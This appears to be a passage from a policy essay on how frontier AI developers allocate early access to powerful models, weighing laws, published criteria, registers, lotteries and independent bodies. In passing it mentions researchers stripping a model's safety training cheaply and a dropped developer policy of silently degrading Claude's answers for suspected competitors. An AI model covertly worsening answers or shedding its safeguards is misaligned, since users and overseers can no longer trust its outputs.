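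Xen's division of responsibility doesn't depend on any of these differences. The community votes on the rules, and the security team only applies them. After an embargo, the team must disclose any controversial decisions it made in private, so that others can object and change the policy. This is easier for Xen than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Xen's users include the companies that develop it and can vote on its rules, while a frontier developer's customers have no vote.

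## Proposals for making the choice accountable

A frontier developer's customers can't vote on its rules, so any rule that binds the developer has to come from a law, a contract or its own promise.

### Current law and the bills in Congress

No AI law in California, New York or the EU determines which organisations get a new model first. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover safety frameworks, public reports on new models and serious incidents. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand information about a model and evaluate it. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to addressing early access. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, developers that sign it must consider phasing in access, starting with registered users and widening it after monitoring has gone well. That is a reason to limit early access, but the code has no rule for choosing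 who gets it. A developer that gave its next model only to its own shareholders would break none of these AI laws, though competition law might apply.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require developers to include some recipients. Under section 311, large developers would have to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. If such a rule had been in force in April, eligible maintainers would have had a right to Mythos Preview, instead of having to apply for access. But Cybersecurity Dive describes the beneficiaries as US-based, which would exclude important projects run from elsewhere, such as the Canada-based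 OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questioned the mandate.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office does not include the duty towards maintainers or any other rule on choosing recipients.

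The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions by the time they deploy it. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, which would cover early access through Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview to secure their own software. However, the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could call its favoured customers evaluators and delay the report.

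The FRONTIER Act would do more to constrain the government's power to restrict models. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. It would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and the developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. LawAI, a legal research group, had called for legislation because the June directive gave Anthropic no due process. A provisional order under the bill could last 45 days, so Commerce could still have restricted Fable 5 for as long as it did in June. But it would have had to defend the claim that a few software flaws threatened a catastrophe. The bill doesn't clearly cover informal requests like the one that limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers.

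Senate negotiators also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Lawmakers in both chambers have focused much more on whether a model can be released than on who gets it first.

### Published criteria, reasons and an appeal

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes standards for the White House's secret framework. Officials would publish the criteria for joining the list of approved organisations. They would also give any developer whose model they restrict a written explanation and the right to appeal to another government authority. The same procedure would also suit an organisation that a developer or the government leaves off a list.

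De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds at which its export rules apply, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. According to Stan, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the September letter asking the White House to publish its framework.

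RUSI also wants developers to agree on published access standards, partly for their own protection. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with Washington. When officials objected to giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and in a poor position to argue. A rule shared with OpenAI and Google would have made it harder for officials to press that objection against one company.

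European banks would have gained the most from such a procedure in April. Anthropic would have had to explain why JPMorganChase qualified and a large German bank didn't. It might have had a good reason, such as the bank's security or the need to start with a few recipients, but the Bundesbank could have contested it instead of appealing to Brussels.

The difficulty is that appeals take time. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so a 30-day appeal would take up more than a third of the period in which a model is new. Simple cases can go faster, since Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. Explaining a refusal can also be dangerous. If officials refuse a company because they believe hackers are already inside its network, a full explanation could warn the hackers. De Mooy would allow narrow redactions for national security, which is sensible as long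 as the body hearing the appeal can read the redacted text.

RUSI concedes that standards bodies move slowly. It suggests agreeing on basic disclosure, shared terms and published criteria before working on formal standards.

### A public register of who had which model

De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on the models it reviews, how long each review takes and its outcome. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure when an administration restricts a model. Neither proposal would identify the organisations that got early access, and nor would the public registry created by the FRONTIER Act, which would list developers.

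A register of recipients would go further. Each entry could give the organisation's name, the model, the date of first use, the safeguards lifted, and any shares, supply contracts or large purchases linking the organisation to the developer. For Glasswing, a register would have shown whether Meta was one of the 40 unnamed members, and whether Samsung and SK Hynix got Mythos before or after they agreed to buy Anthropic's shares. It would also expose a secret partner list that favoured one political party, which the Center for American Progress fears.

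Such a register would also help hackers. Somebody who broke into a listed water company might gain control of a powerful hacking tool as well as the water supply. Unauthorised users already got into Mythos Preview soon after its launch, and thieves stole one of METR's keys. A register would add little risk for CrowdStrike or Cisco, because Anthropic itself announced their membership, but much more for a small utility. Xen publishes its members' names, but the secrets a thief could steal from them usually become public within two weeks.

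Delaying publication of the names would solve most of this. A developer could immediately give the full list to a regulator or a congressional committee, and publish only totals by sector and by type of financial tie. It would publish the names once other organisations could get the same capabilities. Under this rule, Glasswing's members would have become public by October, when Anthropic opened applications for Mythos. The names would come out too late to help a company trying to challenge its exclusion. But readers could still learn from the totals that, say, 40 of 50 recipients were investors or major customers, and a developer expecting to publish the names would need to be able to defend its choices.

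### An independent body to set the criteria

Publishing the criteria achieves less if the developer can write them to suit itself. Supporters of an independent body argue that a private company has no legitimate authority to write them at all, because choosing who gets early access is political.

If a developer decides to favour organisations that help democracies defend themselves, its unelected staff have to decide which countries are democratic enough. They also need policies for an ally whose government is becoming authoritarian, a country where two factions each claim to be the government, and a powerful dictatorship that demands the access its neighbours have.

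A developer that gives its model to "credible defenders" first still has to decide whose safety is more urgent. An American company will tend to think of the firms that protect infrastructure used by Americans. A German may consider the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, a more credible defender than CrowdStrike, because its job is to protect Germany. Both are competent, so technical expertise can't settle which should get the model first. Anthropic in effect made this decision when it chose its first named partners, all of them American.

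This is a convincing argument that the choice is political, but it doesn't show that another institution would choose better. An American regulator would also answer to Americans, and would probably have done little for the BSI in April. An international regulator could weigh Germany's claim, but the June directive showed that the US government can cut off foreigners' access within hours, regardless of what anyone else has decided.

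Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have national AI safety institutes or an international standards body run access. They sort models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A model's tier is

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S),

where the four terms are the tiers suggested by its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. One high rating is therefore enough to put a model in the top tier. Mythos 5 would almost certainly go there, and only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use it.

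The formula determines how strict the checks should be, but not which of two vetted banks goes first when there is room for only one. Deciding who has a "legitimate need" also requires as much judgement as deciding who is a "credible defender". Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes competing private bodies that government would authorise and oversee. Developers would join voluntarily and get protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse of models. Such bodies could also certify a developer's rules for early access. Developers might choose the least demanding certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

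Whichever kind of body does the work, having it write the criteria and hear appeals would be safer than having it pick the recipients. If it picked them, companies would have the same reason to please the body that they now have to please the developer. The Xen Project already separates writing the criteria and hearing appeals from picking recipients.

### Guaranteed access for testers

Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that outside testing isn't fully impartial while developers decide which researchers get access, what they can study and when their access ends. The FRONTIER Act would remove some of that control. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic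 risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. By contrast, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing some conclusions about GPT-5.6's risks.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Accenture might fail because it sells services built on frontier models, and METR might have to explain the free tokens it receives. But each developer would still choose and hire its own verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to keep its client happy. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

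None of this would guarantee access for public institutes such as AISI, which still depends on developers' cooperation. A law could require developers to give such institutes their most advanced models before release. If Anthropic had been subject to such a law, Germany's BSI would not have had to ask the company questions about a model it couldn't test. But if every country passed one, a developer would have to give an unreleased model to dozens of governments, some of which might use it to attack others. Joint testing by a few institutes would reduce that risk, but the governments would have to agree on which institutes to trust.

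Independent researchers need protection from lawsuits and bans more than they need early access. Someone who tests a released model for dangerous behaviour can look like an attacker, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated checks will sometimes flag legitimate research. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which developers would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Attackers would claim good faith too, so someone other than the developer would have to review disputed cases.

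### A duty to treat similar applicants alike

Ramzanali and Rajan's duty of neutrality would apply to all of a developer's customers. A version for early access could require the developer to treat similar applicants alike unless it could point to a relevant difference.

Anthropic would have had to justify giving Claude 4 to Cursor but not to Windsurf on launch day. It could have argued that OpenAI was about to own Windsurf and might learn from Claude's answers. That difference would be relevant, but it might justify only stricter terms, not a refusal. OpenAI eventually accepted stricter terms with SpaceX, a company it had much better evidence against.

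However, no two applicants are identical, and a company with good lawyers can nearly always find a difference afterwards. The duty would therefore need a list of acceptable reasons, fixed in advance. The list could include weak security or a past breach of contract, but should not include "strategic fit". Even then, the duty wouldn't help a company choose among equally good applicants when there are too few places.

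### Three ways to fill 100 places

Suppose 300 organisations pass a published test for early access to a new model and the developer has room for 100. Sixty of the 300 have ties to the developer as investors, suppliers or large customers. To keep the arithmetic simple, every organisation in a group gets the same scores out of ten.

| Group of 100 applicants | With ties | Reach | Ability to use the model | Need for help |
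| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software vendors | 45 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Banks and utilities | 12 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Hospitals and open-source projects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

If the developer invites whomever it likes, it can give places to any number of the 60 organisations with ties, from none to all. Outsiders can't tell favouritism from judgement, because everyone on the list is qualified.

A developer that knows its applicants can rank them by published criteria and still favour its partners, without mentioning any of them, through the weights it chooses. If reach counts for 50 per cent, ability for 30 and need for 20, the vendors score 7.8, the banks and utilities 6.3, and the hospitals and projects 4.1, so the vendors take every place. If need counts for 60 per cent and reach and ability for 20 each, the scores are 5.4, 6.2 and 7.0, and the hospitals and projects take every place. Both sets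 of weights are defensible, but the first gives 45 places to organisations with ties to the developer and the second gives them three.

In a lottery, each applicant would have a one-in-three chance of winning. On average, 20 organisations with ties would win, and the number would fall between 14 and 26 about 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Places for organisations with ties | What the developer can still influence |
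| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | 0 to 60 | Every name |
| Ranking, mainly by reach | 45 | The weights, and any score that needs judgement |
| Ranking, mainly by need | 3 | The weights, and any score that needs judgement |
| Lottery | About 20 | Who qualifies, and how many places there are |

A lottery is also the easiest method to check. If 35 organisations with ties won, outsiders would have good reason to suspect cheating, since the odds against that result in a fair draw are far more than a thousand to one. But the developer could still bias the result before the draw. If it tightened the test so that 100 applicants without ties failed, the average number of winners with ties would rise from 20 to 30.

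A lottery ignores how much each organisation matters. If ten of the 300 make the operating systems and browsers that everyone uses, nearly seven of them would miss out on average, and everyone's security would suffer. Reserving ten places for them would solve this and only reduce the other 290 applicants' chances from 33 to 31 per cent. The reserved places would need their own published test. If unsuccessful applicants had priority in the next round, every qualified applicant would have had a turn by the fourth release.

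That combination is probably the fairest way to ration a model when the shortage is real. The number of places also needs checking, because a developer that is short only of chips could admit all 300 applicants and give each a third of the usage.

### Time limits and broad release

De Mooy wants models to be released by default if officials don't finish a government review in time. To keep a restriction past the deadline, officials would have to cite a legal authority and give their reasons. Rosenquist, in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, suggests an "N-1" rule that would restrict the latest models but not the generation before. As AI progress speeds up, a fixed delay of 90 days would put outsiders further behind each year, while an N-1 delay would shrink if new generations came faster. But the developer decides what counts as a new generation, and could keep a model restricted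 by postponing its successor.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to restricted access itself. He argues that a few companies are creating a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need their approval to do the most advanced work. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks its real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

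He also argues that cloud computing and modern software grew on an internet that anyone could build on without permission, which was possible because particular engineers chose to keep its basic protocols open. He adds that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so shutting most researchers out of the frontier makes AI more dangerous.

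The safety argument is strong for research into how models fail, but weaker for a model that writes working exploits, because defenders need time to fix the flaws first. Releasing the weights would also make safeguards easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, with under $200 of computing.

Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons that gives scientists from many institutions the computing and models to work at the frontier. He doesn't call for unconditional openness. Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar proposal, with lasting support from government, industry and philanthropists. Such a commons would reduce researchers' dependence on a few companies, but it wouldn't have enough chips for every applicant, so it would need fair rules for deciding who gets access as much as Anthropic does.

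A time limit on invitation-only access could let more organisations apply without removing the safeguards. If Anthropic had been allowed to run Glasswing by invitation for only 90 days, it would have had to take applications from 6 July, three months earlier than it did. Applicants would still have had to pass security checks. This would have helped the European banks, and Mythos would not have gone to everyone while most of the reported open-source flaws were unpatched.

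A strict limit might backfire. A developer that had to open its early-access list after 90 days could instead share the model with nobody outside and use it only internally. The limit would then keep other companies from getting a long head start but give the developer's own staff an even longer one. A law could reduce this incentive by starting the 90 days when the developer first uses a model internally for real work, but regulators would need to know which models the developer was running.

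### Access for several independent institutions

Forethought's advice to share powerful capabilities among several independent institutions matters most for internal use. Forethought also wants governments to require this of developers through procurement contracts, regulation and legislation. Contracts could work soonest, because the US government can set terms for what it buys without waiting for Congress. When the NSA got Mythos Preview, for example, the terms could have required Anthropic to give the same model to a body that oversees the agency.

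*The coup that arrived early* raises a problem with any voluntary version of this. Leaders of AI companies are among the people best placed to restrict access to a dangerous capability, but Forethought also considers them among the most likely to misuse it. They could share the model only with institutions that were friendly to them or easy to cut off.

Institutions meant to act as a check would therefore need access that the developer couldn't end at will. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed term, and a court could settle disputes. A separate company could host a copy of the model so the developer couldn't simply switch it off. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, and an institution with guaranteed access is harder to stop if it misuses the model.

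Another weakness of purchasing contracts is that the officials who write them may be the ones the sharing requirement is meant to check. An administration that wanted exclusive access could leave the requirement out or choose loyal institutions to receive the model. A statute that named the recipients, such as Congress's auditors and the courts, would take longer to put in place but would be harder for one administration to undo.
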